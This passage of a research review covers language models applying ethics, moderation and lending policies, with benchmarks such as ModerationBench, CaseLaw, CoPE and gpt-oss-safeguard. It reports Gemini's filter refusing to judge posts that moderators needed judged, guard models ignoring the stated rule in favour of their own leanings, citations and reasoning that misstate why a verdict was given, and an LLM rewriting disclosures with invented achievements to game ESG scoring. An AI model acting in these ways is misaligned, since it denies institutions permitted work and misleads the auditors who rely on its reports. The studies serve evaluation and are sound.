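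Vendors also sort the news into their own categories. MSCI has 28 for controversies and RepRisk has 108, and neither set matches the Norwegian criteria. A fund that buys this data must work out which categories correspond to its own rules, whereas a model could check the original article directly against the fund's criterion.

### Misread and unsupported allegations

Vendors publish little about how well models do this kind of reading. One exception is *Aligning ESG Controversy Data with International Guidelines through Semi-Automatic Ontology Construction* (Iwata, Comte and colleagues, 2025). Three of its five authors work at RepRisk, though it describes an experimental method, not the company's product.

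The researchers started with the ten principles of the UN Global Compact, a set of commitments on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A model turned each principle into three patterns of violation, such as a company violating the rights of indigenous communities. Models then searched English-language news articles for these patterns and extracted who had done what to whom. The researchers checked the results against 200 samples labelled by people, for a total of 2,000 decisions across the ten principles.

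The best model, GPT-4o mini, was right on 91% of the 2,000 decisions. But people had found a violation in only 196 of them, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 90%. GPT-4o mini found 80 of the 196 violations (41% recall) and raised 62 false alarms (56% precision). GPT-4.1 had the same precision but found only 31 violations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 27.

GPT-4o mini did poorly on two of the subjects that the Norwegian fund names, finding 4 of 14 cases of forced labour and 3 of 16 cases of corruption. It missed many violations that an article implied but did not state. It also mistook general descriptions of poor working conditions for forced labour. An ethics council would regard that as a serious error, because the two accusations are very different.

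When the researchers gave the model only a short description of each principle and the whole article, it found 166 of the 196 violations but also raised 411 false alarms, many with no support in the text. This might still be the better choice for a first scan that people will check, since a reviewer can reject a false allegation but can't recover a violation that the model missed. It would be a bad choice for a system that acts on its flags without human review.

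All three models are well behind today's best, and the numbers for individual principles are small. The comparison also favours GPT-4o mini, because the samples came from articles it had selected. The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to look for than of how often a current model makes them.

Models can also get facts wrong when they read a company's own reports. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested seven open models on 100 machine-generated questions about ESG reports from EU-listed companies. The models' scores for factual correctness ranged from 0.387 to 0.449. They were small, with 2 to 30 billion parameters, but institutions that want to keep their data in-house may well consider models of this size.

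### Mistaken identity

An accurate allegation can be about someone other than the company being screened. Names are ambiguous, and abbreviations, subsidiaries and different spellings across alphabets make companies even harder to identify.

Chernakov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for a person's name and reads the top ten results. For each document, a model rates from 0 to 1 its confidence that the text describes a person with that name, how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. The system then combines the evidence into a final score. The researchers tried three models on four groups of people. Average scores ranged from 0.015 to 0.029 for prominent computer scientists and from 0.73 to 0.863 for people under US sanctions.

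The separation is clear, but it doesn't show that the system can tell namesakes apart. The identity question is only whether a document describes "a person named" X, so an article about a different person with the same name would also match. The scientists were also an easy test, because their own publications probably dominate the search results for their names. People on regulators' watchlists, many of whom had received warnings, fines or bans, averaged only about 0.17. A small company with a modest record of misconduct may be more like this group than like a sanctioned oligarch.

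*Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) tested whether models can tell when company names from different countries refer to the same entity. One small model, DeBERTa-v3-base, labelled every pair a match and still achieved an F1 of almost 96%, because about 92% of the test pairs were real matches. In a web search for an obscure company, most of the similar names may belong to other firms, and a model like this would attribute all of their scandals to the company being screened. The study also found that language models gave less stable answers when names contained abbreviations or variations.

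### What the press leaves out

A scan of public information can find only what someone has published. Where journalists can't safely report on forced labour, a company that uses it may look no worse than one that doesn't. A company in a country with an aggressive press may look worse than a competitor that behaves the same way elsewhere. A model that treats a lack of negative reports as evidence of good conduct would therefore favour companies that operate where reporting is dangerous.

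Models' preferences among sources could make this worse. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, over information from individuals and social media. This preference is often sensible, but where the state controls the press, it could lead a model to believe an official denial over a worker's account. Schuster didn't test that situation. The Norwegian fund finds models attractive because they can read local outlets, but Iwata and colleagues used only English-language articles, so their results don't show how models handle those outlets.

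Schuster also found that simply repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the models' preferences.

### One story counted several times

Repetition matters because newspapers often copy each other. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

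Suppose that an allegation is as likely to be true as false, and that each report on it is right 65% of the time. One report raises the probability that the allegation is true to 65%. Three independent reports that agree raise it to about 86%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 65%.

Metales and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction by giving four of them 80 false claims about invented people. The models had no knowledge of these people to check the claims against, which is roughly their position with an obscure company. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

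| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated the copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after a single report, so copies could have little further effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, and its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that they were rewrites of one story.

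A screening system could remove copies before the model reads anything. In one test, researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles. Without a filter, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. Showing it only one report from each group of copies cut this to 9% for plain copies and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

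Rewrites are harder to filter out because a detector based on similar wording misses them. The researchers added a second detector that checks whether a later report names anyone or anything new. It worked well on rewrites by language models, but recognised only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source. Neither detector can deal with outlets that coordinate on a false story without copying each other.

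*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested the effect of telling a model to count each source once. The study used four commercial models and 2,976 artificial cases. In each case, two sources each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question, and the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how much reports from the same source depended on each other. This let the researchers calculate the correct probability exactly and measure each model's error.

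When reports from the same source made their errors independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once in all 744 cases, and their answers became less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in these cases, but the instruction helped it when the reports were pure copies. Accuracy fell because counting a source once discards evidence when its reports are partly independent. A campaign group that publishes three reports on a factory after three separate inspections has provided more evidence than a newspaper that prints one story three times. An institution would need to test the instruction on its own cases, because a model can follow it perfectly and become less accurate.

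### Disclosures written for a machine reader

Companies can also influence what a model reads by changing what they write about themselves. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) studied this using European companies' 2022 answers to a climate questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit disclosure organisation. CDP puts the strongest companies on an "A List". The researchers had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5, then asked it to rewrite those from 100 companies that weren't on the list to sound greener.

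The average score before rewriting was 2.96. It rose by 0.63 when the model could rewrite without restrictions and by 0.56 when it was told not to present plans as achievements. When it also had to keep the original length, the score rose by 0.24. One company had set a target of cutting its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. The unrestricted rewrite added that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction, which the company had not reported. Some of the rewrites that were supposed to stay accurate also contained invented figures.

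These increases matter, though modest on a five-point scale, because most companies' original scores were close together. The distance between the scores of the 100 companies and those of the A List fell from 0.17 to 0.11 after the most restricted rewriting and to 0.02 after the unrestricted kind, which made the weaker companies almost indistinguishable from the leaders. A fund that used such scores to decide which companies to investigate would probably overlook some of those that most needed investigation.

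Asking the model to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one worked somewhat better. The initial distance was larger, at 0.24, and 0.08 remained after unrestricted rewriting. But this method takes many more queries per company, and the model still can't determine from a disclosure alone whether a claimed reduction took place. The study used one fairly weak model as both writer and judge. A stronger judge might be less swayed by rewriting, but companies would also have access to stronger models for writing.

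News articles used to check a company's disclosure may repeat the company's own words. Metales and colleagues classified 150 pairs of matching articles and found that eight pairs reproduced the same press release or statement. A model that finds a claim in both the disclosure and the news could mistake the company's own statement for independent confirmation.

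## Ways of giving a model the policy

An institution has to give the model its policy as well as the facts of a case. Liu and colleagues describe the model as estimating Pr(violation | I, P, C), the probability that content C violates policy P, given an instruction I. For a fund, C would be what it knows about a company and P its exclusion criteria. Institutions can supply P as the policy's whole text, a set of decided cases, or one rule at a time. One system leaves the policy out of the model and decides each case by a vote among similar past cases.

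### The policy text as a prompt

Platforms used to need thousands of human-labelled posts before a machine could apply their policies. Policy experts wrote guidelines, annotators used them to label the posts, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models remove the labelling and training steps. The model reads the policy text in its prompt, so changing the policy only requires editing the prompt.

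The researchers, who work at Spotify, also describe what platforms lose. A misleading sentence in a prompt can affect every case it applies to, whereas in a large set of labels, thousands of others outweigh one annotator's misreading. Annotators also used to test guidelines on invented edge cases and report what was unclear. It is hard to check whether a prompt conveys the policy's intended meaning without comparing the model's verdicts with people's. An institution that uses policy-as-prompt therefore still needs a reference set of cases decided by people, though probably a much smaller one than training a classifier would require.

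The rest of the prompt also affects how well a model applies a policy. Liu and colleagues had a model give a first label, answer narrower questions about the evidence (such as whether the post contained a web address), and then give a final label. This made the model's probabilities less extreme, so a threshold could separate strong cases from weak ones. On one task, when they required 90% of flags to be correct, the share of violations caught rose from 5% to 59%.

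### ModerationBench: a test on Bluesky posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested policy-as-prompt on real posts from Bluesky. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four equal sets:

- random posts
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, spread evenly across nine labels such as "porn", "threat" and "rude"
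- "near-moderated" posts, which closely resembled the labelled ones but had no label
- posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities

Two of the researchers labelled every post independently (kappa 0.813), and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, compared with 84% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, 35% of the near-moderated posts and none of the organisations' posts. "Unsafe" here means any post that should carry a label, so it includes consensual adult content, which Bluesky allows if it is labelled.

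The researchers divided the policy into a "what", a "why" and a "how". The "what" briefly defines each label, in 242 words total. The "why" is Bluesky's Community Guidelines, which explain the principles behind moderation in about 1,600 words. The "how" gives each label's scope and exceptions in about 1,200 words. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft much of the "how" from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. They also drew on Bluesky's transparency report.

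With all three parts in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, near-moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

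The researchers built the near-moderated set from posts Bluesky hadn't labelled, so Bluesky's zero on that set means little. On the posts Bluesky had labelled, all four models scored 0.92 and Bluesky scored 0.91. None of the models flagged any of the organisations' posts.

The random posts are the fairest comparison, but only about 25 of them were unsafe. Bluesky's system caught three of these and Gemini caught about 17, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The ranking of the models is less certain. Gemini and Gemma caught the same share of unsafe posts, and Gemma scored lower because it flagged roughly ten more safe posts as unsafe.

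F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which a platform may not. Nearly half of Gemini's flags on random posts were wrong. At the same rate, Gemini would have wrongly flagged about 15 million of the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers collected from March to December 2025. A platform that minds false alarms much more than misses could reasonably keep Bluesky's cautious system.

Researchers rather than expert moderators wrote the answer key, and they judged each post without the conversation around it. They initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they eventually labeled unsafe. Their agreement on the random posts alone was therefore probably well below the overall kappa of 0.813.

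### Why detailed rules reduced over-flagging

With only the label definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Adding the "how" roughly halved the models' flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The "why" helped less, and adding it to the "how" made some models flag slightly more posts than the "how" alone did.

This is probably because a short definition describes what to flag but leaves out the exceptions. Bluesky's definition of "rude" includes "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". Read literally, this covers someone swearing about a late train. The detailed version exempts crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group, and the detailed definition of threats exempts hyperbole and dark humour. Most human moderators would probably assume exceptions like these, but the models did better when the exceptions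 were written out.

The extra text changed few verdicts. Gemma and Qwen each gave 95–96% of the random posts the same verdict, however much of the policy they had. But since fewer than 3% of random posts were unsafe, removing flags from another 1% or 2% of posts greatly improved precision.

Some of this gain may come from how the researchers built the test. They produced both the detailed rules and the codebook for labelling posts, and both exempt strong language that targets nobody. The prompt may therefore have matched their reading of the policy better than it matched Bluesky's. This is somewhat encouraging for an institution, which would want the model to match its own committee's reading. To get that match, it would have to write down the exceptions its committee makes, including those every member takes for granted.

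Models trained specifically for safety did worse. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts when using its own list and 0.24 when using Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a small model trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13.

### Where the models disagreed

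Gemma and Qwen usually gave the same label. On the posts Bluesky had labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure less distorted than kappa by rare outcomes. Agreement was higher on the other sets.

After each verdict, the researchers asked the model to quote the passages of the policy that supported it. The policy contained 177 rules, counting the definitions. Gemma never cited 50% of them, and Qwen, Gemini and GPT-5.6 each never cited 47% or 48%. The posts in this test covered only nine kinds of harm, so rules on copyright or phishing had little to apply to, and these figures don't show that the models ignore half the policy. A passage quoted after the verdict also may not be the real reason for it.

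The citations are more useful for understanding disagreements. Gemma and Qwen cited more similar rules when they gave the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they gave different labels (0.58). One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labeled it a threat because it promotes violence, while Qwen labeled it safe and cited the allowance for provocative political opinion.

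When the models disagreed, two of the researchers judged which model had the better verdict, but they agreed with each other only weakly (kappa 0.27). A better model can't settle cases like these, because the people checking it don't agree on the answer. The institution has to choose a reading and add it to the policy.

### Decided cases as examples

An institution can also give the model examples of its past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues give the model the short label definitions, ten previously decided posts for each label, ten safe posts and the new post. The model infers the boundaries from the examples and returns a label. The researchers compare this method to common law, which builds on earlier rulings, and giving the model the written policy to civil law, which relies on codified rules.

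They chose the examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how closely they resembled the new post. Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini scored 0.59 on random posts, almost the same as with the full policy. Gemma caught 92% of the unsafe posts, up from 67%, but raised so many more false alarms that its F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

Examples similar to the post being judged did worst. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7% with similar examples and 13.6% with typical ones. Many of the errors were harmless posts that the models called rude. The researchers suspect that the models matched superficial features such as wording.

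The choice of safe examples probably made this worse. They came from verified organisations, which rarely swear, so a harmless post containing a swear word would resemble the rude examples shown with it more than the safe ones.

Examples also contain the mistakes of whoever labelled them. These examples came from Bluesky's service, and the researchers thought that 16% of the posts it had labelled were safe. Gemma flagged 27 of the labelled posts when given the examples but not when given the written policy. The researchers agreed that 22 of the 27 contained no violation.

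Examples were also much slower and more expensive, mainly because the model had to process all their images. Gemma handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with typical examples. The commercial models cost this much for the 4,000 posts:

| Model | Full policy text | Typical examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $41 | $113 | $494 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $63 | $2,001 | $2,553 |

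These costs would be negligible for an ethics council that examines a few hundred companies a year, but not for a platform with millions of posts a day.

### Precedents that vote on the verdict

Lu, Li and colleagues at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote) make greater use of precedent in *CaseLaw* (2026). Their system never prompts a language model for a verdict.

The system takes a post and a library of 40,000 decided cases as input. A model called NoteCap turns the post into a structured summary that lists its main claim, topic, type of expression and six to eight suspicious passages, quoted word for word. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, which the system uses to measure how similar the post is to each case. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and it counts as a vote for its label only if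 the post meets that threshold. The system assigns the label with the most votes. If the post meets none of the thresholds, the system sends it to a person.

Suppose nine of the 16 cases qualify, of which five are labeled "mid-risk", three "low-risk" and one "safe". The verdict is then "mid-risk". An auditor can look up the nine cases and the recorded reasons for each, but the decision did not directly use any clause of the policy.

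The researchers tested the system on posts that set men and women against each other, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exceptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. They adapted CaseLaw by updating the labels and thresholds in the library, without changing the models. The table shows precision averaged over the four levels. Recall was similar.

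| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text as a prompt | 50% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77% | 65% |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model with policy text and retrieved examples) | 80% | 66% |
| CaseLaw | 85% | 83% |

CaseLaw clearly handled the change best. The poor result for policy-as-prompt is weaker evidence, because the researchers tested it with only one fairly small open model, and ModerationBench shows that results depend heavily on the model and on how fully the prompt sets out the policy.

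The system also needs new labels when the policy changes, although it needs no retraining. Someone has to decide the affected cases again under the new policy, and there were about 8,000 of them in the library if the changed labels were spread evenly. The researchers already had both sets of labels because they had built the test that way.

Few ethics councils have decided enough cases to fill such a library. Norges Bank, for example, excluded 88 companies on the Council on Ethics' advice in a decade. The Council also reasons from familiar cases, but where CaseLaw only compares how similar two companies' summaries are, the Council can argue about which differences between the companies matter.

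The typical failure comes from an unbalanced case library. If one label is much more common than the others, it can win votes just because there are more cases with that label to retrieve. Near-identical cases are also a problem, because one mistaken decision stored several times can outvote better precedents. Lu and colleagues recommend balancing the labels and leaving out cases that add nothing new.

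### Checking one rule at a time

A long policy can also be split into separate rules that the model checks one by one. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype that does this at Erste Bank in Austria. Staff there have to apply a 50-page lending policy to one case after another, and they sometimes overlook a requirement. The policy isn't an ethics mandate, but applying a long ethics mandate poses a similar problem.

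In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the policy's 90 paragraphs one at a time. It keeps a paragraph only if the paragraph sets a concrete requirement for the content of a loan application and sample applications contain the relevant information. It then writes the requirement as a structured rule, with any conditions and exceptions. In five runs it extracted 34 to 36 rules each time, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. Those 33 included all 16 rules that an expert had marked as critical.

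In the second stage, the model checks an application against each rule separately and gives its evidence. It can return "compliant", "non-compliant", "policy exception" (a permitted departure that staff must document), "missing information" or "manual review required". The separate verdict for missing information is valuable because it stops the model from treating a lack of evidence as compliance.

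Voboril ran 36 rules on each of 11 real applications, for 396 checks. The model marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant and 25 as missing information, and sent two for manual review. It found 11 of the 13 exceptions that the bank already knew about. In one of the two misses, it identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application had already disclosed it. In the other, it didn't determine whether conditions listed from an earlier loan applied to the new one.

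The model also found problems that reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral. But it tended to flag too much, and its precision is unknown because the bank's expert examined only selected findings. Staff would have had to check nearly ten findings per application, some of them duplicates, though that may be acceptable for a loan worth millions.

This method is easier to audit than a single prompt because people can inspect and correct the extracted rules before the model uses them, and can tell whether a wrong verdict came from the extraction or the check. But some policies don't divide neatly into separate rules. For example, Norway's Council accepts a looser connection between a company and a violation when the violation is especially serious. A system that checked seriousness and connection separately would lose that trade-off unless someone wrote a third rule to combine them.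 Extraction could also discard a paragraph on the mandate's purpose because it sets no concrete requirement.

### The objection that a prompt is not enough

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that writing a prompt can't replace the way communities govern themselves. In their view, moderation is more than applying written rules, because moderators discuss hard cases, members appeal decisions, and norms change as people argue about them. The written rules leave out much of what moderators know. If a model takes over, members lose the practice that gave them this knowledge, and they may start to rewrite their rules to suit the model.

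The results from Bluesky support part of this. Models given only the short definitions flagged far too much, as one would expect if those definitions leave a lot unsaid. Adding about 1,200 words on scope and exceptions removed much of the error, so people can write down at least some of what moderators take for granted. Majumdar and colleagues can't show how much remains, because the labels they scored the models against came from researchers who saw each post out of context.

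Neumann and colleagues also point out that the company that made a model sets its own instructions, which take priority over an institution's prompt. In the Bluesky test, Google's safeguards similarly put Google's policy ahead of Bluesky's, though through a filter rather than a prompt. When the prompt included examples, the filter blocked Gemini from judging 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, many of them sexual. These are the posts a moderator needs to judge. With written instructions alone, Gemini refused at most 0.7%. The open models, which an institution can run itself, refused none, so institutions can avoid this problem if they are willing to do without some commercial models.

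The argument about authority is harder to test, because an F1 score can't measure who ought to decide what a community allows. How much authority a community loses depends on what the model replaces. On Bluesky, six of the nine labels already came from Hive's classifier and fixed thresholds, with no discussion among members. Replacing that system with a model that reads the policy takes little authority from the community, much less than replacing the volunteers who run a small forum would.

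Precedent-based methods don't fully answer the objection, even though they leave the original decisions to people. They need new decisions as norms change, and an institution that gives most of its cases to a model will have fewer people making those decisions. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, partly because a model can't be held responsible for its mistakes.

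### Platforms that already use language models

Meta is using AI to replace some human review, not only to assist reviewers. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on new AI tools. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta had built these tools on large language models. By June, Meta said AI did 50% of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The company wants models to handle 90% of reviews for some types of content by the end of the year (heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*).

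Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to let AI take the lead only where it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. Meta reports that in early tests its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

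In November, Meta gave a broader comparison, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It said that, on average, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and find 10% more violations. These figures are relative, so we can't tell how often the models are wrong without knowing the human error rate. If people are wrong in 10% of cases, for example, the models would still be wrong in 8.7%.

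Meta does publish absolute figures for its enforcement as a whole. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the share of content removed by mistake in one quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1%. The total was hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. Precision is more informative because it counts only the content Meta acted on. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, gives Meta's precision for the third quarter of 2025 as over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, which means that about one in eight Instagram removals was a mistake.

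Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of its decisions, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. But the 2025 figures cover every enforcement method and come from a period when Meta was still testing its more advanced models, so they don't measure those models' error rates.

Meta employees gave The Guardian a much less favourable account, which Harrison Dupré summarises. They said the models miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. They also said some teams have lost half their staff. Both accounts could be true, since an average improvement can hide worse results in particular languages. Meta claims to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but its announcement gives no error rates by language.

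## Whether the model follows the text or its own values

A model that recommends excluding a maker of nuclear warheads from a fund may be applying the fund's mandate, or it may be reproducing a general disapproval of nuclear weapons from its training data. In the second case, it would recommend the same thing even if the mandate allowed them. Comparing the model's verdicts with a committee's can't distinguish these explanations when the committee's rules and the model's leanings agree. The difference appears when the rules change, or when an institution with unusual rules uses the same model. For example, if Norway's parliament adopts the proposed exception for nuclear-weapons producers from certain allied states, a model that relies on its own leanings would keep flagging companies the fund is allowed to own.

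### The reversed-clause test

Policy sensitivity is the share of cases whose verdict changes as it should when the relevant clause changes. To measure it, a tester has the model judge each case under the mandate as written and again with the relevant clause reversed. In a third run, the tester changes a clause unrelated to the case, which should not affect the verdict. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes anyway.

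Suppose a fund excludes producers of nuclear weapons, and the tester picks 20 such companies that breach no other clause. The reversed clause says the fund may invest in them. The irrelevant change lowers the coal threshold from 30% of income to 25%, which can't affect companies with no coal business. The table shows, for two imaginary models, how many of the 20 companies each one excludes.

| | Mandate as written | Nuclear clause reversed | Coal clause changed | Policy sensitivity | Flip rate |
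|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 20 | 6 | 19 | 70% | 5% |

Both models match the committee perfectly under the original mandate. Model A does not apply the nuclear clause, and a test that measured only consistency would rank it above Model B.

The tester should also include some tobacco producers, which the fund excludes under all three versions. Otherwise a model that clears every company whenever the mandate contains the words "may invest" would get full marks. Deleting the nuclear clause is a different test from stating a permission, because deletion leaves the mandate with no rule on the subject. Even a single verb can change the verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) points out that a ban on attempting an operation and a ban on completing it can give different verdicts on the same failed attempt.

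### Classifiers that barely respond to the rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure that Model A illustrates "rule blindness". In one of its examples, a rule requires companies to delete personal data within 90 days, and a company keeps it for 400. A guard model, trained to screen text for violations, correctly flags the company, but it still does so after the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

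Some guards, such as Llama Guard 3, can't follow an institution's written rule because they never receive it and work from a fixed list of harms. Guards that do receive the rule can also fail to follow it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and removed only the violated clause, so that the right answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to accept custom policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Just reordering the clauses cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

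Li and colleagues built a guard, LPG, to tie each verdict to a specific clause. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated clause with its permissive counterpart, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, yet it correctly identified the governing clause's position in the list 91–95% of the time. LPG's correct citations could therefore mislead an auditor, because the cited clause usually did not determine the verdict.

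Sadhu and colleagues also built a test designed to prevent shortcuts. Each of its 200 sets pairs two rules with two scenarios, making four combinations. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90, while the scenarios describe one company that kept its data for 400 days and another that kept it for 30. Each rule and each scenario appears once with a violation and once without, so a system that reads only the rule or only the scenario can do no better than chance. Guessing would get all four combinations right in about 6% of sets, while LPG did so in 1%.

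A general-purpose model got no set entirely right when it had to answer immediately, but got about three quarters of them right when it could reason step by step. The researchers tested only 40 sets with one prompt, so the true figure could be anywhere from 59% to 85%, but even 59% would be a large improvement.

A model that rarely changes its verdict when the rule changes doesn't necessarily have strong values of its own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for grading medical answers and found that a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. But the model was poor at the whole task, since it changed its verdict in only 38% of cases when they kept the criterion and replaced a good answer with a bad one. Testers should therefore change the facts as well as the rule,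 to see whether the model responds to either.

### CoPE and Contradictory Example Training

One remedy is to train a model on examples that it can't get right without reading the policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did this with a nine-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 2. Their method, Contradictory Example Training, shows the model the same post with different correct labels under different policies. A post that belittles a religious group violates a policy against microaggressions but complies with one that bans only violent threats, so the model can't get both labels right by relying on a general sense of what is offensive.

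The researchers built the training data in five steps:

1. They wrote a moderately strict policy for a subject such as hate speech, with definitions, exceptions and borderline examples.
2. They had a language model reword the policy without changing its meaning, and an automated system labelled the same posts under both wordings. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the posts and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.
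3. They wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions.
4. For some subjects, they made three to five further versions of each policy with small changes, such as dropping one group from the list of protected groups. This gave 15 to 25 policies per subject.
5. They labelled the posts under each policy and trained the model on the combinations of policy, post and label.

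The researchers then tested CoPE on posts and policy variants that it had not seen in training. The table gives F1 scores in percent. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each have a fixed list of harms, so the researchers left each model out for subjects that weren't on its list.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (outside dataset) | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
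| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every subject in the table, even though the researchers estimate that GPT-4o is about a hundred times larger. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and CoPE had some advantage because most of the test labels came from the same process as its training data. On the outside dataset, the four models scored nearly the same. F1 also doesn't measure how often CoPE changes its verdict on the same post when the policy changes, so these scores are only indirect evidence that it interprets policies.

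For an ethics mandate, the second step is the main obstacle. The method needs policies that independent readers would apply almost identically, and the researchers deliberately left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions. Meta's exception for people who quote slurs to condemn them depends on those intentions, and "unacceptable risk" would probably never reach an F1 of 0.9. CoPE is therefore better suited to precise rules than to open standards. It also works only in English so far, and it outputs 0 or 1 without a reason, which leaves an auditor little to examine.

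### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy and reason about it before they label anything. The company released two sizes for download in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them.

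| Model | Correct on all policies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without the extra training) | 32.5% |

Training the models to read policies clearly improved their results, and both sizes did at least as well as the much larger gpt-5-thinking. The percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The test didn't reverse any policies, so it measures accuracy rather than policy sensitivity.

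Unlike CoPE, the safeguard models output their reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps a model combine a rule with a case. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret, so an auditor would still have to compare the reasoning with the mandate.

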